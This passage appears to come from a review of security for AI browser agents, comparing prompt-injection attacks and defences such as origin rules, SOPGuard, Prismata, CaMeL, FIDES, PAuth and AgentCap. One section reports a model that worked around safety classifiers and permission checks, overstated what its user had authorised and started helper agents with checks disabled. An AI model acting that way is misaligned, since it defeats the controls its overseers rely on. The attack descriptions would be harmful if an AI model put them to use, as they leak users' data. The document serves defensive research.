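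The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. VentureBeat reports on tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in computer use rather than browsing. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks apparently fail in some scenarios however often they are repeated, so the formula can overstate the risk from repeated attacks on one target.

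Dependence between attack outcomes is more worrying across many users. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the attacker would gain access to ten mailboxes on average. But all thousand assistants may run the same model with the same safeguards, so the email might fail or succeed against nearly all of them. An average rate doesn't show how likely widespread success is.

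### Exceeding scope without an attacker

Assistants can also go beyond what the user authorised even when nobody is attacking them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may carry out a harmless request in a way the user never intended, and that errors can compound over a long task until the agent acts outside its intended scope. It adds that the layers of defence against attackers may also help prevent such accidents.

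Anthropic saw rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, used by its own staff, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries.

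Failures like these are another reason to improve the model, because they involve no planted text for a scanner to find. Developers also have to run permission checks where the model can't turn them off, because a model that is trying to be helpful may treat a check as an obstacle to the task.

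## The case for extending browser origin rules to the assistant

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions, so a third camp wants the browser to limit what the assistant can do next by applying rules like the same-origin policy to it. To enforce these rules, the browser would need to know which site a piece of text came from and where the assistant is about to send something, but it wouldn't need to judge whether the text is an attack.

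### A channel the same-origin policy doesn't cover

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an assistant can move data between sites without using a script. It reads a page on one site because the user asked it to, keeps the text in its conversation history, then opens another site and types the text there.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the first page the source and the second the sink, and distinguish manual transfers from automated ones. Someone who copies an address from an email into a shop's order form knowingly moves data between origins. The same-origin policy was never meant to prevent this, only to stop software from making such transfers without the user's knowledge. An assistant is software, but it makes transfers in a way that browsers reserved for people.

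Users want many of these transfers. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Banning all such transfers would make the assistant much less useful, so an origin rule for assistants has to separate wanted transfers from unwanted ones. The same-origin policy could mostly avoid this problem because few websites need their scripts to read unrelated sites' pages.

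### What seven assistants could reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that prompt injection sometimes works and wanted to know what the browser would still prevent. They put harmless test pages on two domains and asked each assistant to read the pages, type into them and recall them later. Some pages contained an iframe, which is a page embedded in another page and can come from a different origin. Advertisements often appear in iframes.

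| Assistant | Read iframes from another origin | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, in its "auto browse" mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission to switch modes | With permission to switch modes |
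| Brave Leo, Copilot in Edge, Firefox AI mode | No | No | No |

They demonstrated a full theft only on Atlas in agent mode. When the user asks for a summary of a page, planted text leads Atlas to put content from another origin into a form that the attacker controls. This worked both when the outer page stole from the iframe and when the iframe stole from the outer page. The second is more worrying in practice, because sensitive sites usually refuse to load inside other people's pages, but plenty of pages with private content carry advertisements.

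Gemini, Claude and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft because they could read across origins and type on pages. The study's simple injections failed against all three, but the browser would not have stopped a better one, so users were relying on the model's resistance alone. An attacker could also use the same access to submit forms on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage because, as an extension with access to every site, it could run its own code inside any page or iframe. Claude and Atlas in agent mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

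Copilot ignored iframes, even those from the same origin as the page, but it was the only assistant that freely read other open tabs from any origin. According to its responses to the researchers, it couldn't operate websites at the time. Copilot in Edge now can, which makes its access to other tabs more important.

One of the problems can occur without an injected instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list facts it had gathered from pages on different sites. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false telephone number, Comet might later have given the user that number as the bank's own. A rule that only checks where the assistant writes wouldn't catch this.

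Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't always tell whether an assistant was unable to do something or merely declined. If it merely declined, a cleverer prompt might change its answer. Firefox's limit was clearly built in, because its AI mode sent the model only the outer page's text, after the user clicked a button, and displayed the whole prompt in the chat.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla had not replied when the paper came out. OpenAI's reason is weak, because the study is about what an assistant can reach once an injection succeeds. A company that waits for a working injection before it limits this access depends entirely on its model to resist attacks.

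The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' plain-language summary, updated in April, is milder and advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. It credits Brave, Edge and Firefox with stronger security and fewer features. (Microsoft supported the work with gifts.)

For developers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner set out seven directions:

- define clear interfaces between the web and the agent
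- isolate agents by origin
- record where all of an agent's information came from
- track or limit what moves between origins
- reserve some sensitive actions for real users
- work out permissions from the user's task
- standardise all of this across browsers

Google had already begun on some of these, and other researchers have since built versions of several more.

### Chrome's origin sets

Google launched Gemini's auto browse feature, the agent in Chrome, on January 28, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). By October it had reached paying subscribers in India (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, 2026). Parker's design gives the agent two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read origins on the read-only list, and may also click and type on those on the read-writable list.

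In the shopping example, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery site read-writable. The agent could then add the recipe's ingredients to the cart, but couldn't post anything on the recipe site. If the recipe page contained an advertisement from an origin on neither list, Chrome would not send it to the model. Withholding content from the model prevents it from following instructions in that content or leaking it.

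A gating function decides which origins belong on the lists by judging whether each proposed origin is relevant to the user's task. The planning model can propose a new origin but can't add it, because text in the web pages it has read may have compromised it. The gating function never receives untrusted page content, so an attacker's text can't influence it directly.

This judgment would have been easy in the attack on Comet, because summarizing a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail. It is harder when the task is vague. "Deal with the messages about my flat", for example, might reasonably involve a mailbox, a bank and a letting agent's website. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't explained how Chrome determines relevance or how well the process withstands malicious input.

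Another restriction covers web addresses that the model writes. An address can contain private data, and opening it sends that data to whoever runs the site. Chrome therefore has a fixed check that limits model-written addresses to known, public ones, which should block an address built from the contents of someone's email.

The User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model, approves or rejects each action the planner proposes, based on whether it serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered web content. After a rejection, the planner can try again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Google took part of the idea from CaMeL, a research system covered in the next section. The Critic should be good at catching actions unrelated to the task. It will have more trouble when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user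 but with a different target, such as a booking at a different hotel.

Parker gives no success rates for the Critic, but in *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues tested a guardrail with much the same structure on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and on the extension Nanobrowser. The guardrail withholds page content from the model that makes the high-level plan, and another model compares each action with the plan, the user's request and the previous actions. The attack success rate fell to 0% on both, from 89% on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser.

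On BrowserOS, withholding page content from the planner stopped 85 of 100 attacks, and the checking model caught the other 15. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 20% to 14%, because a planner that can't read the page sometimes guesses wrong. For example, when a user asked for a trending post on a forum, the planner picked the first post. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without page content, and its task success stayed about the same. The attacks each targeted a single step, opening a web address, and were not tuned to beat the guardrail, so their 0% success rate is weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

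In December 2025 Parker wrote that Google had first implemented a simpler version of the design that tracked only the read-writable set. This probably explains why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading iframes from other origins a few weeks later, although the gating function might also have classified those iframes as relevant. The latest public account, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 4, 2026), describes both the Critic and a limit to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" as parts of Chrome's protection. It doesn't mention a separate read-only set, so it's unclear whether Google has shipped one.

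Even the full version has the same gap as separate site permissions. The sets control which sites are involved in a task, but data can move from any site in the session to any writable one. If a task needs both the user's mailbox and a travel forum, the agent could still post private mail on the forum. To prevent this, a browser has to track the data itself.

### Following data from site to site

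Wang and colleagues first measured how often assistants move private data to the wrong site. Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of source page, such as banking and email, with five sinks: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The assistant does a legitimate task involving private information on the source page, then a second legitimate task on the sink page, where an attacker has planted a request for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the assistant writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. Most of the pages are synthetic, so no real user's data was at risk.

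All five browsers in the study leaked data. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked in 3% to 42% of runs when the sink was Reddit, depending on the source, and in 81% to 100% when it was Google Forms. This difference makes sense because an attacker controls only one post or comment on Reddit but can write an entire form, where a request for personal details is also less suspicious. When the researchers used another model to refine the planted text, the range for Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%.

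BrowserOS also moved data across origins with no attacker present. The user asked it to summarize the whole page and type the summary into a text box there. The page contained an iframe with private information from another site, and the summary included that information in every run. The result is less alarming because the user had asked for the whole page and few sites with private data let other pages embed them. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the assistant visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

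Their remedy, SOPGuard, works in four steps:

1. Whenever the assistant reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the assistant produces something new from stored text, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before the assistant types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
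4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

If the assistant makes a piece of text d from earlier pieces d₁ to dₖ, its set of origin labels O(d) is:

O(d) = O(d₁) ∪ O(d₂) ∪ … ∪ O(dₖ)

SOPGuard pauses a write when the text's origin labels, O(d), include any origin other than the receiving page's. For example, a sentence that combines a flight time from an airline's site with a meeting from a calendar has two labels, one for each site. SOPGuard pauses before the sentence is typed into Discord, and also before it is typed into the calendar, because of the airline label.

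The second step is the hardest. SOPGuard has the language model itself work out which earlier pieces of the history it used. Attaching the label of every page in the history to everything the assistant writes would be safe, but nearly all writing would then trigger a warning once the user had visited two sites. Wang and colleagues scored the model's labels by their overlap with a human's, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Text from two sites that has lost one label will still trigger a warning on a third, but if the model wrongly gives stolen text only the sink's label, SOPGuard lets it through.

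With SOPGuard, the violation rate in BrowserOS fell to zero in every setting of the benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically detectable loss in task success. The researchers also tested attacks designed to corrupt the labelling. Handwritten attacks had almost no effect, while machine-refined ones raised the violation rate slightly, after many more attempts. An attacker can therefore still manipulate SOPGuard through the model that assigns the labels, but this is much harder than fooling the assistant alone.

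Wang and colleagues also tested five programs that try to detect planted text, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. Tracking origins seems better because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack and covers accidental leaks too.

### When the last check is a user prompt

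The fall to zero depends on how Wang and colleagues define a violation. They treat a transfer that the user approves as a manual one, which the same-origin policy allows. If a user approved every warning, the violation rate would therefore still be zero, even though the attacker received all the data. The result shows that SOPGuard asked for approval before the leaks in the benchmark, but the study didn't test how people would respond.

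These prompts improve on ordinary site permissions because they appear only when data is about to move from one site to another, and they name both sites. A user who wanted a summary and sees a warning about moving data from Gmail to Reddit has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

These warnings help much less when the user does want to move data between sites. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to send a shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord. The warning names the shop and Discord, as the user expects. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the warning doesn't identify the data, so it would look the same if the assistant had added a card number. Showing the exact text would help, at least when it is short. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are sceptical of any defence that relies on users paying attention, because earlier research found that people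 often miss warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

### A rule with no prompt

The security company Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that needs neither a prompt nor a model's judgment. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks on several agentic browsers, which it doesn't name because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Attacks move data between these zones in four ways.

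| Movement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat | The assistant reads a hostile page or PDF |
| Context in | Private data enters the chat from a site | The assistant opens the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | The chat changes something on a site | The assistant logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| Context out | Data leaves the chat for the internet | The assistant opens an address that contains private data |

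Injection alone can mislead the user. Combined with context out, it can also leak the conversation, and with context in as well, it can let an attacker steal from the user's accounts. The Comet attack combined all three.

Under Trail of Bits' rule, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and each file counts as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the assistant may make any request. If it has one origin, the assistant may contact only that origin, so Comet could not have opened Gmail after reading Reddit. If it has two or more, the assistant may make no requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

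A browser could enforce this rule with a few lines of ordinary code, and an attacker's instructions couldn't override it. But the rule would also prevent much of what people want from an agentic browser, such as carrying ingredients from a recipe site to a grocery site or comparing prices in two shops. Trail of Bits would allow web searches only while the list is empty, since results mix text from many sites and a search query can carry data out. It calls the rule a long-term proposal that needs more research.

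The rule also allows two kinds of leak. If a user types something private into the chat and then opens a hostile page, that page is the only origin on the list, so the rule lets the assistant send it the private text. Other attacks stay within one site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant collected contact names and pieces of other messages, which it could then send out through Instagram's own chat. Neither this rule nor SOPGuard would have blocked the attack, because it involved only one origin.

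### Control within one page

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) addresses this weakness by treating parts of the same page differently. In its main example, Alice asks her assistant to order a bow tie from a shopping site where Eve has posted a review telling assistants to reset Alice's password. The review, the "Buy" button and the link to the account settings all share an origin, so an origin rule can't separate them. Inspecting the assistant's actions doesn't help much either, because "click element 101" might mean buying a tie or changing a password.

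A model has to read the page to decide which buttons Alice's task needs, and Eve's review might mislead that model too. A web page is a tree of nested elements. For each button, link or text box, Prismata gives a language model only Alice's request and the path from the top of the tree to that element. The model then decides whether the element is within the task. Eve's review is on a different branch from the account settings link, so her text can't influence the decision about that link, and Prismata disables it.

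Some buttons sit beneath text that users wrote. Prismata handles these by applying an idea from Biba's 1977 security model. It reads the path one layer at a time, starting at the top. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", or site code that marks user content, it lowers the trust level of everything below that point before reading further, and nothing below can regain a higher level. Prismata removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Each element gets the stricter of the two results, and ordinary code then blocks any action that exceeds it.

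Villa and Tan tested Prismata with three kinds of hostile pop-up on copies of real websites. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the assistant completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. Without an attack, Prismata reduced task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the assistant lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do. In a smaller test, none of the adapted attacks succeeded.

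Pop-ups differ from Eve's review because an assistant can usually do its task without them, and removing them does little harm. In the test closest to the password example, the attack tried to change a user's email address through the site's own settings. Prismata blocked it every time, but the attack had succeeded only once in 21 tries without Prismata, so there was little room for improvement. The evidence for the bow tie case therefore comes more from the design than from the experiments.

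To find out how often the design fails, Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real web pages. Only 1.2% had something clickable or fillable beneath them. In 94 cases, about 0.1% of the total, there was no preceding heading or marker that Prismata could use as a warning. Most of these were plain links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, and excluding all the links leaves 15 cases. These numbers are encouraging, but language models did the labelling, and the numbers count places on pages rather than attacks. An attacker who finds one such place on a popular site can use it repeatedly.

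Prismata leaves several other cases open:

- If the task involves reading reviews, a fake one can still persuade the assistant to buy a bad tie, as with the kettle.
- Prismata works on text, so instructions hidden in images can get past it if the assistant also looks at screenshots.
- Some tasks need untrusted content and all of the site's functions at once, which leaves little to restrict.

Prismata is also slower and more expensive than SOPGuard. In a 20-task comparison, model costs rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with results from earlier pages stored and reused. The total time spent on model requests grew about two and a half times, although some of those requests run at the same time. Prismata also doesn't track where data goes after it leaves a page, so a browser would still need something like SOPGuard for transfers between sites.

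### When an attacker controls a page's process

All of these defences assume that the browser and the assistant's software work as intended. Lee and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker exploits a browser flaw to take over the process that displays a page. Site isolation is meant to keep such an attacker away from other sites. The researchers tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven AI extensions, and all nine failed. An attacker could give the assistant orders as if they came from the user, or read its stored data, such as past conversations.

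The nine products had a sensible basic structure, with the assistant's main program in a separate, more trusted process. But that program has to exchange messages with the processes that display pages, and its developers had trusted those messages too much. Lee and colleagues give four guidelines:

1. Verify that each user request really comes from the assistant's own panel.
2. Let processes that display web pages access only the stored data they need.
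3. Keep sensitive information, such as account keys, in the trusted process wherever possible.
4. Protect the user's request from being overridden by text on web pages, for example with the guardrail tested on BrowserOS and Nanobrowser.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but worried about its strong assumption that the attacker already has a working exploit for the browser. But from 2023 to 2025, researchers disclosed Chrome flaws that allowed this kind of takeover, on average at least one every two months. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes.

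The first three guidelines are ordinary software engineering, and developers can follow them without solving prompt injection. BrowserOS fixed the flaws that Lee and colleagues reported and substantially redesigned how its parts communicate. The researchers confirmed that a similar attack worked on the new design, this time without exploiting any flaw in the browser.

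## The case for capability-based authorization

Origin rules can detect that text is moving from Gmail to Reddit, but they can't determine whether the user asked for it. They also miss attacks like the one on Instagram, where the data never leaves the site. Supporters of capabilities instead derive permissions from the user's request. A request to summarise a message authorises the assistant to read that message and nothing more. Software can set these permissions before the assistant opens the message, so text planted in it can't expand them.

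Code outside the model then has to enforce the limit, because a model that has just read a stranger's email can't reliably judge what it is authorized to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the check at the moment the assistant calls a tool, which is a function such as "send email" that ordinary software runs for the model. The exact action and its details are available at that point, so the software can check whether the user delegated it. A valid login doesn't show that the user did, because a program can misuse permission it legitimately holds, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote in the billing directory.

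### CaMeL: planning before reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a model that acts and a model that reads. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this idea. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the notes there.
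2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer in a variable that the planning model never reads.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm.

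If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may be misled, but the program has no line that forwards a mailbox. The email can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, distinguishes attacks on a plan's steps from attacks on the data they handle. Separating the models stops attacks on the steps, while the tags are meant to stop attacks on the data. In this example, a policy could block the notes from being sent to anyone who isn't on their list of permitted readers.

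The design got a warm reception. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection before CaMeL.

CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but a tag describes a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capability gives its holder the right to do something. CaMeL needs a separate policy to turn tags into decisions, and a loose policy will let bad data through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

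Later tests by other researchers support the distinction between steps and data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. These succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL. Planted instructions almost never worked, even without a defence.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, with several recent models. Attack success rates were about 6% or lower against both defences, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from roughly a quarter to two-thirds, depending on the model and the defence.

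### FIDES: labels on information

The planner in Microsoft's FIDES chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, and FIDES hides any data that would make the planner's later choices untrustworthy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the two labels that FIDES gives each piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

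When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter labels:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

integrity(x and y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

For example, if Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two rules. An action with consequences must come from trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for some arguments, for instance by requiring an email's recipient to come from a trusted source but letting its text include material from the web.

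In a simple assistant, these rules would block nearly everything useful. Once the assistant reads one email from a stranger, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and it can no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have an isolated model summarise the contents into another variable. An attacker could still make the summary wrong or empty, but could not change who receives it.

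Sometimes the planner has to know what the email says before it can choose the next step, such as when the user asks it to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering "yes" or "no", and a policy can accept that answer as safe because one bit is too small to contain a planted instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

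The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, simulating a workspace, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner with no enforcement, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. These are the researchers' own counts, which exclude cases that they judged harmless or that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

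On a simple average of the four settings, completion of ordinary tasks fell from about 84% with the unprotected planner to about 50% with FIDES and enforcement. An ordinary planner under the same policies completed only 42%, so hiding data recovered some of the loss. FIDES also did better with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which completed 68% of the travel tasks compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Better planners should reduce the loss further, but some of it is intentional, because many banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

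### Progent: rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of rules between an ordinary agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, so developers don't have to write a policy for every possible task.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. After looking up the user's Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to send the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

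The policy therefore has to gain permissions after the agent has started reading untrusted text. Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare each new policy with the old one. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but someone must approve any that adds them. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though the test automatically approved every permission expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rate came from a language model that usually wrote sensible rules and from code that enforced them. With careful human review, attack success fell to zero, and attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised it only slightly.

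Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't detect the deception. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but users would still end up in the wrong hotel.

### PAuth: paying a quarter of a balance

A policy can set a sensible limit without capturing what the user asked for. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a $500 spending cap doesn't mean an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. Their system, PAuth, tries to authorise the exact payment.

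In one example, a user asks an assistant to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Under OAuth, Chase would ask the user whether the assistant may make transfers. The user would have to either give up on the task or agree, which would also permit the assistant to send other amounts to other people.

More detailed scopes wouldn't help much. A scope for "transfers up to $500" still allows a transfer of the wrong amount or to the wrong recipient, and a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient would be unmanageable. A newer OAuth extension can include exact values, but nobody knows the right value until Citi reports the balance. Chase could then ask the user to confirm the payment, but in a longer task the user would have to confirm many such calls, some with intermediate figures they never specified.

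PAuth sends the user's signed request to both banks. A language model at each bank translates it into a small program, and ordinary code extracts the part that determines the calls to that bank. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice. Chase's slice amounts to:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, my Citi account, balance / 4)
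```

Chase needs to know the balance but can't trust the assistant to report it. Citi therefore returns an envelope, a signed record of the balance and the calculation that produced it. If the balance is $1,200, the envelope contains the number 1,200 and the call to Citi's balance function. The assistant passes the envelope to Chase with its request to transfer $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is over 1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the requested amount. If the assistant asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

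Neither bank has to trust the assistant, because the assistant can't forge Citi's signature or alter the user's signed request. Even an assistant infected with malware can't get a different payment past the check.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which adds a set of shopping tasks to AgentDojo's. PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks without asking the user anything further. It stopped all 634 adversarial calls and asked the user about them, so a careless user could still approve a bad call. The adversarial calls changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool, or skipped a condition.

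The 100 out of 100 result applies to requests that the researchers had reworded to be complete. As first worded, only 71 went through without a prompt. For example, one task asked the assistant to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels", with the details in a message. The reworded request gave her name, email address and the two channels. In real use, the assistant could read the message and propose the new wording, but an attacker might have written the message. PAuth highlights the added details, and the user has to notice if they are wrong.

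PAuth's perfect score against adversarial calls is to be expected if the bank's model translates the request correctly, because exact matching will then catch any call that differs from it. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. Four language models produced correct programs in the tests, though three of them worked on only some of the tasks. Longer and messier requests will presumably cause more errors. Most of these should lead to an unnecessary prompt, because PAuth blocks any call that doesn't match the translated request.

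PAuth's guarantee depends on several things working properly:

- The assistant's interface shows the user the real text that they are signing.
- Connections between the parties are secure.
- Each server's language model translates the request correctly.
- Each server tells the truth about its own data, such as Citi about the Citi balance.
- The user reads every request carefully before submitting it.

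The servers also see the text of the request, which reduces privacy. In the researchers' implementation, every connected server receives it, so if a request mentions both a medical appointment and a bank payment, the bank would learn about the appointment.

Adoption may be the biggest obstacle, since banks and websites would have to run the checks themselves. Sharma and colleagues suggest that less sensitive sites could use a trusted go-between that checks the calls and holds the OAuth tokens. This would be easier to introduce, but an attacker who compromised the go-between would get all the access the tokens grant.

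### AgentCap: short-lived permissions and checked arguments

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the assistant has no standing right to use a tool. It requests permission from a policy engine before each call, and the engine issues a signed token if the request passes its checks. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

A token specifies one action and resource, the stated purpose, the assistant and session it belongs to, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the assistant must already have permission to check the balance. An assistant can pass a permission to a helper, but only with the same or tighter limits.

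The policy can also forbid dangerous combinations, such as access to both sensitive data and a way to send it out, a rule that separate site permissions lack.

Even a token this narrow can send money to the wrong person. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and a transaction record contains planted text with the attacker's account number. The assistant requests permission to send one payment, with bill payment as the purpose. The request has the correct action, purpose, session and time limit but the wrong recipient. A 30-second lifetime doesn't prevent the theft, because the attacker needs only one call.

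AgentCap checks where important arguments came from. Developers mark the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from outside as untrusted. For example, AgentCap rejects a payment if the account number appears only in untrusted text, but can allow it if the user also gave the number in the request. PAuth provides the same protection by including the recipient in the expected call.

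On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks affected only the assistant's reply, which a check on tools doesn't cover. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or fields that nobody had labelled.

| System and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
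|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | Down about 34 points |
| Progent, GPT-4o, original test | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, GPT-4o, AgentCap team's test | 45.6% | About 5% | Down about 13 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |

The two Progent results show how much the measured attack rate depends on the test. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a higher rate, perhaps partly because they restored the two hotel attacks. They also found that Progent's generated rules were often too narrow and blocked legitimate arguments that the rule-writing model hadn't predicted.

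AgentCap had an advantage in these tests because its developers wrote a policy by hand for each setting, using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. They finished the policies before the tests and didn't write rules against particular attacks, but a real office assistant will get requests that its developers have never seen. AgentCap's developers also ran each test only once and haven't yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

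### When a "capability" is only a list of tools

Software for building agents often uses "capability" to mean something much weaker. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three general agent frameworks (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with payments.

All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is authorised before running it. They may check that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but not whether the user wanted money to go to that account. Stripe also lets developers restrict what an access key can do, but within those limits its public toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

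This reproduces the confused deputy problem. In one demonstration, a simulated model that an attacker has compromised issues a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code runs the call. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocks it because the new account isn't on the merchant's approved list. The payment system was a mock-up and the model's output was fixed in advance, so the demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call rather than how often models make one.

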